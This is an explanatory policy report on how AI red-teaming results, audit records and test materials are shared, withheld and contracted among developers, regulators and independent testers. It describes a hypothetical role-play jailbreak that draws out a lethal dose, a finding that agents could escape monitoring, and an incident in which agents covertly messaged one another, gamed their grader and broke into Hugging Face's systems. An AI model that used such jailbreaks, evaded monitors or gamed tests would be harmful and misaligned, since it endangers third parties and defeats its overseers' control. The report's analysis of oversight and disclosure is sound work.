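# Sharing AI red-teaming results and audit records between developers, regulators and independent testers

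## What red-teaming results and audit records contain, and who needs them

AI red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking an AI system to find out how it fails. Developers, the companies that build AI models, do this in-house before a release and often hire outsiders to do it as well. They also run performance tests, and some now submit to audits, which are structured checks of a system or a company's practices against stated claims or requirements. The records of this work include prompts, transcripts of a model's answers, scores, interview notes and reports. The developer usually holds most of them. Others can use them too, including rival developers whose models may have the same fault, regulators, outside researchers, and anyone a system has injured.

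Whether developers and testers should share such records depends a good deal on which records they are. A statement that a model failed a test reveals little, but a transcript of the attack that caused the failure may contain enough detail for someone to repeat it.

### Red-teaming, evaluation and audit

The term "red team" comes from military war games, where it meant the side playing the enemy. It came to AI through computer security, where red-teamers imitate a real attacker and try to break into a particular network. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traced this history in 2025. The term has a looser meaning in AI. Testers typically receive a list of things the model must not do, then prompt it repeatedly, changing tactics, until it does one of them. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defined the practice as "a structured testing effort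 to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", and counted discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour among the flaws.

Participants in the CSET workshop agreed that the field has no settled best practice. CSET also observed that many people use "red-teaming" interchangeably with "capability elicitation", which means testing a model to learn what it can do. A law or contract that requires "red-team results" could therefore be read as requiring a working attack or only a score.

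*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives firmer definitions of related terms. Evaluation is any activity that measures or characterises a model, a system or the organisation running it. Verification means confirming that a specific claim is true. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. Under these definitions, red-teaming is one form of evaluation, and an audit may include several evaluations. In everyday use, though, "an evaluation" tends to mean a prepared set of questions or scenarios with a way of scoring the answers.

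In a hypothetical case, a developer sells a chat assistant to a pharmacy chain, which uses it to answer customers' questions about medicines. A red-teamer spends two days trying to make the assistant name a lethal dose of a common painkiller. It refuses until she poses as a nursing instructor writing an exam question and approaches the subject over six messages. She keeps all her conversations, including the failed ones, and writes a two-page account. A second team runs an evaluation of 800 questions about drug interactions, marked against a key written by two pharmacists. Its records are the questions, the key, the marking rules, the assistant's answers and the score. An auditor then checks whether the developer has kept its public promise that no update reaches customers before passing both tests. The auditor picks thirty updates from the past year, asks for the test record behind each,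 reads the emails approving release, interviews the engineers, and finds that two updates went live untested. The auditor's file holds the sample, copies of the emails, interview notes, working papers and a signed report.

None of this work can establish that the assistant is safe. As CSET put it, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there are none. Its results also describe only one version of a model under particular conditions. "The red team found nothing" therefore means very little to a reader who does not know how long the team had, what it tried and which version it attacked. Those details are in the deeper records.

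### Five layers of record

The records fall roughly into five layers, from the least revealing to the most.

The top level is the bare finding, a sentence or two stating that someone ran a test and how it came out. (For example, "The assistant disclosed a lethal dose when a tester used role-play. This was fixed in March.") Much of what developers publish is of this kind and appears in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that the details of how developers reached the results can be scant.

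The written report adds scope, method and reasoning. Brundage and colleagues want an audit report to state which risks the auditor examined, which it left out and why, including any case where the company denied access. They also want it to give the level of assurance, the conclusions with any reservations, the reasoning behind them, and recommendations. These details can change how a reader interprets a result, and a score alone doesn't include them. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, disclosed that it had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release, although OpenAI had agreed to five, NPR reported. A voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted states that 20 business days or more are often necessary.

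The raw transcripts behind a red-teaming report contain every prompt and answer and, for a system that acts on its own, a log of what it did. They give a reader enough detail to disagree with the tester. For example, a reader might see that the "lethal dose" the model gave is printed on every packet. A reader could also copy the six messages that produced the answer and use them to get it again.

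The fourth layer is the test materials, meaning the question sets, answer keys, marking rules and attack tools, including any parts the tester has not yet used. A transcript records only one session, but anyone with the materials can rerun the whole test or train a model until it passes. Often it is the tester who needs to protect these materials. Brundage and colleagues ask developers to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test inputs and outputs without explicit consent. They add that in biosecurity the questions and answer keys may themselves contain information that should not be widely published.

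The last layer is the developer's internal logs and documents. Brundage and colleagues' list of what an auditor might ask for includes system logs, records of how a company allocated its computing power, board minutes, approval emails, request tickets, escalation threads, earlier compliance reviews and user complaints. An auditor can use these records to establish who knew of a fault and when. For the pharmacy assistant, they include the email approving the Friday update.

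The order is only a rule of thumb for how much a reader learns about the system and the company, not for how much damage a leak would do. For example, one sentence disclosing that a named model can help someone make a pathogen could be more dangerous than a year of board minutes.

### Who could use which layer

| Party | Most useful layer | What the party could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | All five, though testers may hold back their materials | Repair the fault; decide whether to release |
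| Contracted testers | Internal logs and documents; earlier testers' reports | Check the developer's claims; spend their time on untested ground |
| Uninvited researchers, who test without a contract | Written reports and transcripts | Reproduce a result; avoid rediscovering a known fault |
| Rival developers | Transcripts, or a report detailed enough to rebuild the attack | Look for the same fault in their own models and fix it |
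| Regulators | The full report, and the logs where they doubt it | Check compliance; order a remedy |
| Injured third parties | Transcripts of the failure; internal documents | Show what went wrong and what the developer knew |
| The public, including business customers | The bare finding or a summary | Decide whether to use or trust the system |

The argument for sharing records between rivals is that some flaws are transferable, meaning they also appear in other developers' models. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, point to the prevalence of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) that work across different companies' systems, and call for infrastructure to distribute flaw reports to everyone affected. In an example from *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), researchers found a way to extract a model's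 training data and disclosed it to OpenAI, which patched it, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination could have prevented this. Perhaps it could, though the episode doesn't show whether Google lacked the finding or had it and failed to act. They also point out that many well-known AI vulnerabilities have no known fix. In those cases, a rival who receives the transcript still has no patch, but does have a warning and a reason to add other defences.

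Verifying a safety claim takes more than a transcript. Brundage and colleagues propose that another auditor, given the unredacted report and the same access, should be able to reproduce the key steps, except any techniques unique to the first auditor, and reach similar conclusions. Few people would have both the full report and that access. Under their scheme, the company's board, its relevant executives and in some cases regulators receive the full report. Other employees and relevant government bodies could receive a lightly redacted version. Outsiders could receive a public summary that the auditor attests is fair, so they would be relying more on the auditor than on the evidence.

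Testers also save time when they can read one another's work. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. A team that already knew about the nursing-instructor trick could spend those days on something else. Having a second team repeat the test blind still has some value, because agreement between two teams that haven't compared notes is better evidence than one team's finding.

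After harm has happened, people differ in which layers they need and how soon. If a customer takes an overdose on the assistant's advice, the pharmacies need the bare finding within hours so that they can switch the assistant off. Months later, the customer's family needs the transcripts and internal emails. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to help assign liability accurately after an incident, and a favourable audit to help clear a company that behaved responsibly. Yet under their distribution scheme, the family would receive the public summary, like any other outsider.

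### Sharing, reporting and response

Records also move through different channels. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published in May 2026 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes three that people often confuse.

Information sharing is continuous and happens before any particular harm occurs. Companies, researchers and governments exchange information with one another to learn collectively and prevent harm. This is typically voluntary; in March 2025, the Forum's members signed an agreement to share certain safety findings. Incident reporting begins after an event that meets a set definition. The company notifies an authority within a fixed period, usually because the law requires it. Information flows only from the company to the authority, so that the authority can oversee the industry. Incident response takes place in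 real time once someone has identified an incident. It aims to contain the damage and recover, and who talks to whom depends on the case.

A near miss is a good test of these categories. Suppose the pharmacy assistant's developer is a week from releasing a new model when its red team finds that the nursing-instructor trick also gets the model to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen. Engineers block the trick and the release goes ahead. Nobody has been harmed, and nobody outside the company used the model before the fix. The Forum would treat this as something to share. It considers voluntary channels generally better suited to near misses and other early signals, and it gives preliminary findings from internal red-teaming as an example of what a developer might choose to tell a government agency.

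The case changes if the engineers find that the trick also works on the model already on sale. The company must then find out whether anyone has used it, which is response work. It must also notify an authority if the applicable law counts a serious risk as an incident, but it may stay silent if the law requires actual harm. The transcript in the file is the same in both cases. The Forum's scheme therefore works well for designing channels but less well for sorting findings, because a finding can move from one channel to another within hours.

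If near misses are shared only voluntarily, a regulator also learns of them only when a developer decides to report them. The Forum argues that companies will hold back if joining a sharing forum can trigger a legal duty, and that overly broad definitions produce so many reports that the serious ones get lost. Both effects are plausible, but the Forum offers no figures for either, and its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) are among the companies that would have to file the reports.

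### The American reporting duty of 2023

For a little over a year, the United States had a reporting requirement that did not fit neatly into any of the three channels. Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to national security or public health. The companies had to describe their training activities, how they protected their model weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model), how their models had performed in relevant red-team tests, and what measures they had taken in response.

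The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security collected the first answers through a mandatory survey issued on January 26, 2024. That September, it proposed a rule (Federal Register, 2024) that would make the reporting permanent and quarterly under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Companies would report, among other things, the results of red-team tests on whether a model made biological weapons easier for non-state actors to obtain, could discover and exploit software vulnerabilities, or could replicate itself. The Bureau promised to treat everything it received as confidential.

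The government would thus have learned of the pathogen near miss without an incident to trigger a report. A written account of the results would probably have been enough, although the statute also allows the government to inspect a company's books and records. Because of the confidentiality promise, rivals and outside researchers learned nothing new.

President Trump rescinded the requirement on his first day in office in January 2025, calling it overly burdensome, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. Three days into the term, he signed another order telling agencies to remove barriers to American AI leadership, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. He could rescind the requirement without asking Congress because it came from his predecessor's instruction to use a power that Congress had granted.

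In June 2026, Trump's *Executive Order 14409* directed agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. CIO Dive described the order as an about-face prompted by the debut of the Mythos model. The framework covers access to models and doesn't require developers to share test results, though the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* suggests that companies that take part may face more probing questions about their red-teaming results. Developers' current reporting duties come from other laws.

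## Confidentiality: trade secrets, personal data and unpublished tests

A developer that declines to hand over a test record often cites confidentiality. The word covers four different claims, which protect different parties. The developer has trade secrets, which are worth money because rivals don't have them. Users and staff have an interest in the personal data a record contains about them. Testers want to keep unpublished questions and marking rules from the developers whose models they test. A record may also contain information that belongs to an outsider, such as a contractor whose software the developer uses or a company that an AI agent has broken into.

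A developer can waive only its own claim to confidentiality. A company that develops an AI pharmacy assistant may show a rival how its filters work, but that gives it no right to pass on a customer's questions about her antidepressants.

A third party's claim to confidentiality is the easiest to overlook. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the outside investigators' report. Hugging Face presumably had a right to keep some of that information confidential, such as details of its network. But such a broad right to redact would also let a developer remove facts that are merely embarrassing to it.

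### The legal test for a trade secret

Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) similarly requires that the information is secret, that it has commercial value because it is secret, and that whoever controls it has taken reasonable steps to protect it. Under the directive, a collection of known facts can still be secret if people in the field don't generally know the particular combination.

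Some parts of a test record meet these conditions easily. A developer's design for a filter against the nursing-instructor trick would be useful to competitors, who can't see it from outside. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists other things developers have commercial reasons to hide, including model weights, architecture, training methods and the procedures a model uses to generate its answers.

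A test finding on its own is harder to classify as a trade secret. If anyone with an account can get the pharmacy assistant to name a lethal dose, others can easily discover the weakness, and the U.S. Code doesn't treat reverse engineering or independent discovery as improper ways to acquire a trade secret. Before release, the same finding is secret, but its commercial value is debatable. The preamble to the European Union's trade secrets directive treats information as valuable if its unlawful disclosure would probably harm the holder's business or financial interests, which could cover a damaging test result. However, under the preamble, the holder should also have a legitimate interest in keeping the information confidential, and avoiding embarrassment probably doesn't qualify.

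A developer can plausibly claim an attack transcript as a trade secret, because a rival could use it to find and repair the same fault in its own model without paying for the red-teaming. But helping other developers repair such faults is also the main reason to share transcripts, so trade secret status doesn't settle whether a developer should withhold one.

### Confidential disclosure and publication

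A trade secret can be shared and stay protected if its owner limits who knows it and binds them to secrecy. Under the U.S. Code, someone who learns a trade secret under such a duty and discloses it without consent has misappropriated it. A developer can therefore give a transcript to a tester, an auditor or even a rival under a confidentiality agreement, keep its trade secret protection, and have a legal claim against anyone who breaks the agreement. If the developer publishes the transcript, it loses that protection because the contents are no longer secret.

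The US Supreme Court applied this reasoning to safety data in *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency health, safety and environmental data to register its pesticides. It argued that the agency was taking its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids, when it disclosed the data or used it to assess competitors' applications. The Court agreed that trade secrets could be property, but said that an owner who discloses one to people with no duty to protect it loses the property right.

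The outcome then depended on the confidentiality rules in force when Monsanto submitted each batch of data. There was no taking of data submitted before October 22, 1972, because Monsanto had no express promise of confidentiality. Nor was there a taking of data submitted from October 1978 onward, because the statute by then specified how the agency could use and publish submissions. Between those dates, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets that the company had marked as such. Disclosing that material contrary to the guarantee would be a taking unless the statute's arbitration scheme compensated Monsanto adequately.

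A legislature that wants to publish red-team results is therefore in a much stronger position if it says so before developers submit them. For the same reason, the Commerce Department's 2024 promise of confidentiality to AI developers would probably have made later publication expensive. The European Union directive does not override other laws that require disclosure. It also treats an auditor's access to trade secrets as lawful where the law requires or permits the audit, although the auditor is still bound by any duty of confidentiality.

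xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has brought the takings argument against a modern AI law. California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, and xAI sued in December 2025. On March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, report that the court accepted that datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets but criticised the company's "generalized, abstract pleading". According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI had acknowledged that many companies' datasets overlap, and hadn't alleged that its own were unique or that its methods of cleaning them were distinctive.

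The ruling is preliminary, and IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* describes an appeal as part of the litigation ahead. LawAI points out that the law also covers models released before its enactment, which could strengthen xAI's case. The dispute concerns training data, but the same definition of a trade secret applies to test results. A developer that withheld an entire transcript as proprietary could expect a court to ask which parts were secret and why a rival would want them.

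### Personal data in transcripts

Many red-team transcripts contain no user data because the tester invented the conversation. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) say in *External researcher access to closed foundation models* that research on these models often involves no personal data and so raises fewer data-protection problems than research on social media. An exception is a test that gets a model to repeat personal information from its training data. The tester's own name may also appear, but it is easy to remove.

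Incident logs and audits of deployed systems contain many real user conversations. Harrington and Vermeulen observe that people use chatbots in private, may type in personal or commercially sensitive details, and strongly expect that nobody will pass them on.

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable person. A developer needs a legal basis to share it, such as consent or a legitimate interest that users' own interests and rights don't outweigh. The new use must also be compatible with the reason the developer collected the conversations, though scientific research counts as compatible if there are suitable safeguards. The developer must have told users what kinds of recipient might get their data, and may share only what the recipient needs. If the recipient works purely on the developer's instructions, the two need a contract saying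 so. A recipient that decides independently how to use the data also takes on the main legal duties. Sharing health information needs a further justification, such as explicit consent, and sending data outside Europe is subject to extra conditions.

Deleting names may not be enough to avoid data protection rules. A pharmacy customer who mentions her insulin, her village and her job as its only vet is identifiable without her name. Free text is full of details like these, and an automated filter will miss some of them. Replacing her name with a code doesn't help much if the developer keeps the list that links codes to customers.

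None of this bans sharing. Harrington and Vermeulen recommend strict privacy controls and suggest that researchers may need vetting or accreditation. They also favour collecting data directly from users, for example through crowdsourcing, which would free researchers from depending on the developer. But people who volunteer their conversations may differ from those who don't, and someone with an embarrassing or dangerous exchange may be especially unlikely to volunteer it.

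### Why testers withhold their tests

Testers also need to protect held-out tests, whose questions they keep private so that no developer can train a model on them. Suppose an outside team tests the pharmacy assistant with 800 questions about drug interactions. The team would usually send them through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send prompts to a model on the developer's servers. The developer can record whatever arrives. If those records later enter its training data, even by accident, the next version may score well because it was trained on the questions, yet still miss a dangerous interaction that wasn't among them.

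Bucknall and colleagues think testers may also need to hide their methods and scoring. If a developer learns that a tester is measuring only how many dangerous requests the assistant refuses, the developer could raise the score by making the assistant refuse nearly everything, which would also make the product useless. They compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars contained software that recognised the official test from signs such as speed and the position of the steering wheel. An AI developer would find it easier to game a test, since it usually knows when one is under way and controls the system throughout.

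Unpublished tests can leak when they are run through a commercial API. The makers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles, partly avoided this risk when they tested OpenAI's o3 model in 2024. They used a "semi-private" set of unpublished puzzles, which could still leak this way, and held back their fully private set. Some developers promise certain customers not to retain their data, but Bucknall and colleagues say it is unclear whether external testers can get the same promise, or how they could check that a developer was keeping it.

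### The deadlock and the case for mutual privacy

Because of these concerns, neither side wants to show its material first. The tester wants to know exactly which version of the model it is testing, how the developer trained it and perhaps what is happening inside it, but the developer fears a leak. The developer also wants assurance that the tester is staying within the agreed limits and handling secrets properly. The obvious way to get this is to watch the tester work, but that would reveal the unpublished test questions to the developer.

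Bucknall and colleagues define a mutual privacy problem as one in which the evaluator requires information that the model's owner wants to keep from it, and the owner requires information that the evaluator wants to hide. "Information" here includes assurances and access to systems as well as facts.

Bucknall and colleagues argue that external evaluation can't be fully reliable until it protects both the developer and the tester, and that existing arrangements mostly protect the developer. Testing is largely voluntary, so a developer that dislikes a tester's terms can refuse testing without penalty. The tester must then either reveal its questions or not run the test. They warn that a badly drafted legal requirement could reverse the imbalance and leave developers' models insecure.

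Some of the conflict is avoidable. A developer could give every model version an arbitrary identification number, so a tester could tell whether two tests used the same version without learning how it works. A neutral intermediary could see both sides' material and pass on only the results, but both sides would have to trust it and the developer would have to give up some control. The test could also run on hardware that hides the questions from the developer and the model from the tester, although the early demonstration that Bucknall and colleagues discuss still revealed the model's architecture.

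There is a reasonable case against so much secrecy. A developer knows its model best and may be able to improve a test it can see. After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the testers find worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Secret tests are also hard for outsiders to criticise, and a bad question can go uncorrected for years if nobody independent reads it. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers can help by giving testers more information about the model, and that an accreditation body could check the quality of testers' work. They would also allow more openness for less sensitive tests. Their answer seems right for most safety questions, but it requires the public to trust the accreditor.

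### One transcript, field by field

The four claims often apply to different lines of the same document. Suppose the pharmacy assistant's developer uses an internal agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, to sort customer complaints. An outside tester runs sixty old complaints through it to see whether it passes the dangerous ones to a human. In one, a customer reports that the assistant told her to double her heart medication. The agent searches the chat archive, runs a fraud check with a contractor's tool, classifies the complaint as an attempt to get a refund and closes the case. The tester marks this as a failure. A university group studying complaint handling then asks for the transcript.

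| Field | Claim that applies | What would meet the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt: the developer's standing instructions, followed by the complaint | Developer's trade secret; customer's personal data | Summarise the instructions and reword the complaint; allow restricted viewing if the exact wording matters |
| Model output: the agent's reasoning and decision | Usually weak, except where the agent repeats the instructions or the customer's details | Delete the repeated passages and keep the rest |
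| Tool names: the archive search and the fraud checker | Developer's trade secret; contractor's confidential information | Replace the names with plain descriptions |
| User details: name, branch, prescription number and heart condition | Customer's personal data | Delete the identifying details; keep the type of drug if the study needs it |
| Grading rule: fail if the agent closes a case about dosage before a human reads it | Tester's held-out test | Give a summary to most readers; allow restricted viewing for those checking the marking |

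The standing instructions are the most awkward part. If they tell the agent to close suspected refund fraud quickly, that may explain the failure, and a summary that left it out would mislead the university group. The developer would normally write the summary and has an obvious reason to leave it out. It would be better to let one of the researchers read the full instructions on the developer's premises and check the summary against them.

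The shared record has to keep the model output, because it is the evidence of what went wrong. A single output gives a competitor little to copy, but it could use thousands of them to train its own model.

Most readers need to know only that the contractor's tool is a fraud checker. But if the tool itself wrongly flagged the customer, other companies that use it would want to know its name. The contractor's interest in confidentiality then conflicts with theirs, and the developer can't resolve that conflict by waiving its own claim to confidentiality.

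The grading rule is the only field that the tester might show to the university group but hide from the developer, so the two would need different copies. Even a summary of the rule, if precise enough to justify the mark, would give the developer a fair idea of how to pass next time.

### The argument for withholding

When a developer refuses to share a record on grounds of confidentiality, its argument runs roughly as follows:

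1. The record contains information that someone has a legitimate interest in keeping secret.
2. Giving the record to this recipient would create a real risk of a leak or misuse.
3. No edited copy or supervised reading would protect the information and still serve the recipient's purpose.
4. The likely harm from disclosure is greater than the likely benefit.
5. The developer may therefore withhold the record.

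Almost any detailed record will contain something confidential. The risk of a leak depends on who receives the record and how. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) accept that testers working inside a company's offices may come across secrets unrelated to their assessment. They suggest supervising testers, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take off site and imposing a contractual cooling-off period. These measures reduce the risk, but testers will still remember what they have read.

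The weakest claim is often that no edited version would do. For the complaint agent, a mixture of deletion, summary and supervised reading would give the university group nearly everything it needed. How much a recipient needs also depends on the question. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, auditors measuring whether a model treated two groups differently gained more from extra queries and computing power than from seeing inside the model. When they were trying to detect whether a developer had substituted a false response, internal access was decisive. Both experiments used small models that the researchers had trained for the purpose, so the results may not apply to commercial systems. They suggest that refusing internal access could have little effect on one audit but severely limit another.

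The developer will find it difficult to weigh the harm of disclosure fairly against the benefit, because it bears most of the harm and much of the benefit goes to other people.

The main objection to confidentiality is that developers can use it to hide unfavourable findings. They have motives to do so. Charnock and colleagues say that companies may worry that assessors will uncover improprieties that carry legal or reputational risks. Harrington and Vermeulen cite similar risks as part of the reason leading developers don't open their training data to researchers. Bucknall and colleagues add that a company may have a commercial reason to obscure which version of a model it submitted for testing. These motives don't prove that any particular developer has buried a result, but outsiders can't tell whether a deletion protects a valuable method or the company's reputation.

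Developers reply that theft and imitation are real dangers. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a leaked training method could save a rival a lot of money. Goyal and colleagues note that people can use even ordinary API access to work out a model's characteristics, extract its training data or train a copy. xAI made a similar argument against California's training data disclosure law, saying it "hands competitors a roadmap", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

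The risk that competitors will use the information is a good reason to protect weights, training methods and the design of safeguards, but not to withhold the finding that an agent wrongly closed 14 of 60 dangerous complaints, which wouldn't help a competitor build anything. Charnock and colleagues would let developers redact sensitive information but leave the tester in control of the report, so that a company can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. They also want the tester to state whether any redaction is material to the conclusions, which would at least warn readers that something important is missing.

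## Contracts that decide what a tester may see and publish

When a developer invites testers in, the two sides settle most confidentiality questions in a contract before work begins. The contract matters most in an embedded assessment, in which independent testers get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually inside its offices. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, carried out the first one at a leading AI company in March 2026. By November, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to host outside teams. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI says no standards exist yet for this kind of work. Contract terms vary a good deal, even between testers at the same company.

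### The usual terms

The scope is the set of systems, dates or questions that the tester may investigate. A narrow scope keeps the work manageable but limits which problems it can reveal. Suppose the pharmacy assistant's developer hires a tester to check whether the company's monitoring software flags dangerous behaviour by its internal agents. The tester may find that the software works well and never learn that nobody reads the alerts.

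Access terms list the systems and documents the tester can use and the staff they can talk to. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving testers the same access as employees who do similar risk work, plus a procedure for requesting more. The developer would grant each request unless it had a specific reason to refuse, and would tell the tester that reason. Talking to staff is important because documents can be out of date. For example, an engineer may know that a colleague switched off a safeguard that the policy document still describes.

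Physical safeguards can make developers more willing to grant this access. Testers can work on company laptops in a locked room, with an escort and a log of what they open, so the developer needn't send login details over the internet. Other fields have similar arrangements. A bank under inspection by the European Central Bank must give the inspectors a lockable room, where they can read the relevant systems but not change them. In some American patent cases, the opposing side reads source code on the owner's secured computers and can't take copies away.

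A non-disclosure agreement forbids the tester to reveal what it learns. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract under which a testing firm may not publish confidential information without the developer's consent. Since nearly everything a tester learns inside a company is confidential, such a clause can cover the whole report. The agreement can also require a cooling-off period before a tester joins a competitor. Reuters reports that companies have also discussed having employees watch the testers work and barring anyone from being embedded at two AI companies at once. Charnock and colleagues propose preserving testers' whistleblowing rights and agreeing in advance what happens if a court demands their records.

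Notes and copies need their own rules, because a tester's notebook may contain as many secrets as the developer's files. The developer might ban copies from leaving the building, have a lawyer review the notes, or require the tester to leave them with a third party. Charnock and colleagues accept such controls but warn that overusing them could undermine the tester's independence. If the developer later disputes a finding, a tester who can't consult the notes will struggle to defend it.

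Before publication, the developer usually reads a draft and points out errors. This review is useful because outsiders do misread unfamiliar systems, but it needs a time limit. In principles for outside assessors published in September, OpenAI also asked for time to fix findings before they are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is reasonable for a security flaw but harder to justify for a finding that nobody could exploit.

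A redaction right lets the developer remove information even when it is correct. Charnock and colleagues summarise limits on this right that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September. A developer could remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" is the loosest of these categories, since any bad safety finding might reduce a company's sales. The ban on removing unfavourable findings should stop developers from using the category that way, but enforcing the ban means proving the developer's motive.

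Editorial control is the power to decide what a report concludes and how it is worded. Even when a tester has full editorial control, redaction can remove evidence from the report, leaving readers with a conclusion but not the evidence that supports it.

Some contracts might also include an exit clause, which lets the developer stop publication altogether. Charnock and colleagues say the tester could still disclose that the engagement took place, its purpose and its dates. A company may be more willing to start an assessment if it has this option. But the public might then see only the reviews that went well, although a company that kept using its exit clause would attract suspicion.

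The last term, escalation, determines where a tester can take a dispute or a serious finding that the company ignores. The options are a senior employee responsible for safety, the board or another oversight body, and a government agency. Charnock and colleagues recommend using the first two now and adding government for particularly serious concerns that the company has not addressed.

### Three engagements in 2026

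In 2026, METR took part in three engagements with very different terms. Charnock and colleagues describe its pilot at Anthropic. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers four companies. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

| | Pilot at Anthropic | Frontier Risk Report | Investigation at OpenAI |
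|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2026 | February to March 2026 | July 29 to August 16, 2026 |
| Testers | One METR employee, on site for three weeks | METR, collecting information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, on site for six days |
| Subject | Part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents | What the companies' best internal models could do, and how the companies used and monitored them | What OpenAI's agents did, and why |
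| Access | The monitoring systems, which the tester tried to defeat | The models, their raw reasoning, and nonpublic information from each company | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages to one another, and nine OpenAI researchers |
| Publication | Anthropic saw the findings first; METR published with redactions | Each company approved which nonpublic information METR could disclose | OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information |
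| Main gap | Whether staff acted on the alerts | Most of the work was not embedded | No ability to query the main model; safeguards out of scope |

The Anthropic pilot is the best evidence so far that testers with employee-like access find problems that other testing misses. The tester found several previously unknown weaknesses, including a way for agents' activity to escape monitoring. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. But the pilot involved only one person examining one part of one company, and a follow-up is only tentatively planned.

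The Frontier Risk Report covered more ground in less depth. Charnock and colleagues note that the companies answered METR's detailed questionnaire, which brought out information missing from the companies' public documents. METR then wrote a private report for each company and, after the companies had approved the disclosures, a public report about all four. This let METR compare rivals without showing them one another's confidential material. But METR could know more than it could publish, so readers must partly rely on its judgement. METR intends to repeat this periodically, whether or not a company is about to release a model.

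### The Hugging Face investigation

Before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI was running agents through ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a target program. ExploitGym's makers estimated that roughly 30 to 40 percent of the tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. They worked together to trick the grading software, and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grading software worked.

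Whatever duty OpenAI had to report the attack to an authority, it invited the outside investigators voluntarily. On July 29, the two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they for internal use, testing or eventual release?
2. What instructions had the agents received?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
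6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the ExploitGym test itself contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question. It is a fair one, given how many tasks were impossible, but it is also the most likely to shift some of the blame to someone else's test.

The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI also set the period under review, June 26 to July 13. Its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after July 13, but both fell outside that period. The investigators could therefore explain what the agents did to Hugging Face but couldn't say whether OpenAI should have stopped them.

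The original plan allowed two days on site. For the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. That search may miss agents that did something else of interest. The investigators got better records by using their right to state limitations. After they wrote in their second draft that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back for a third visit, with 1,196 transcripts chosen by a much simpler search for agents that had used the main message board.

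They also checked how complete the records were by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90 percent of it. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the sampling tested completeness without relying only on OpenAI's word.

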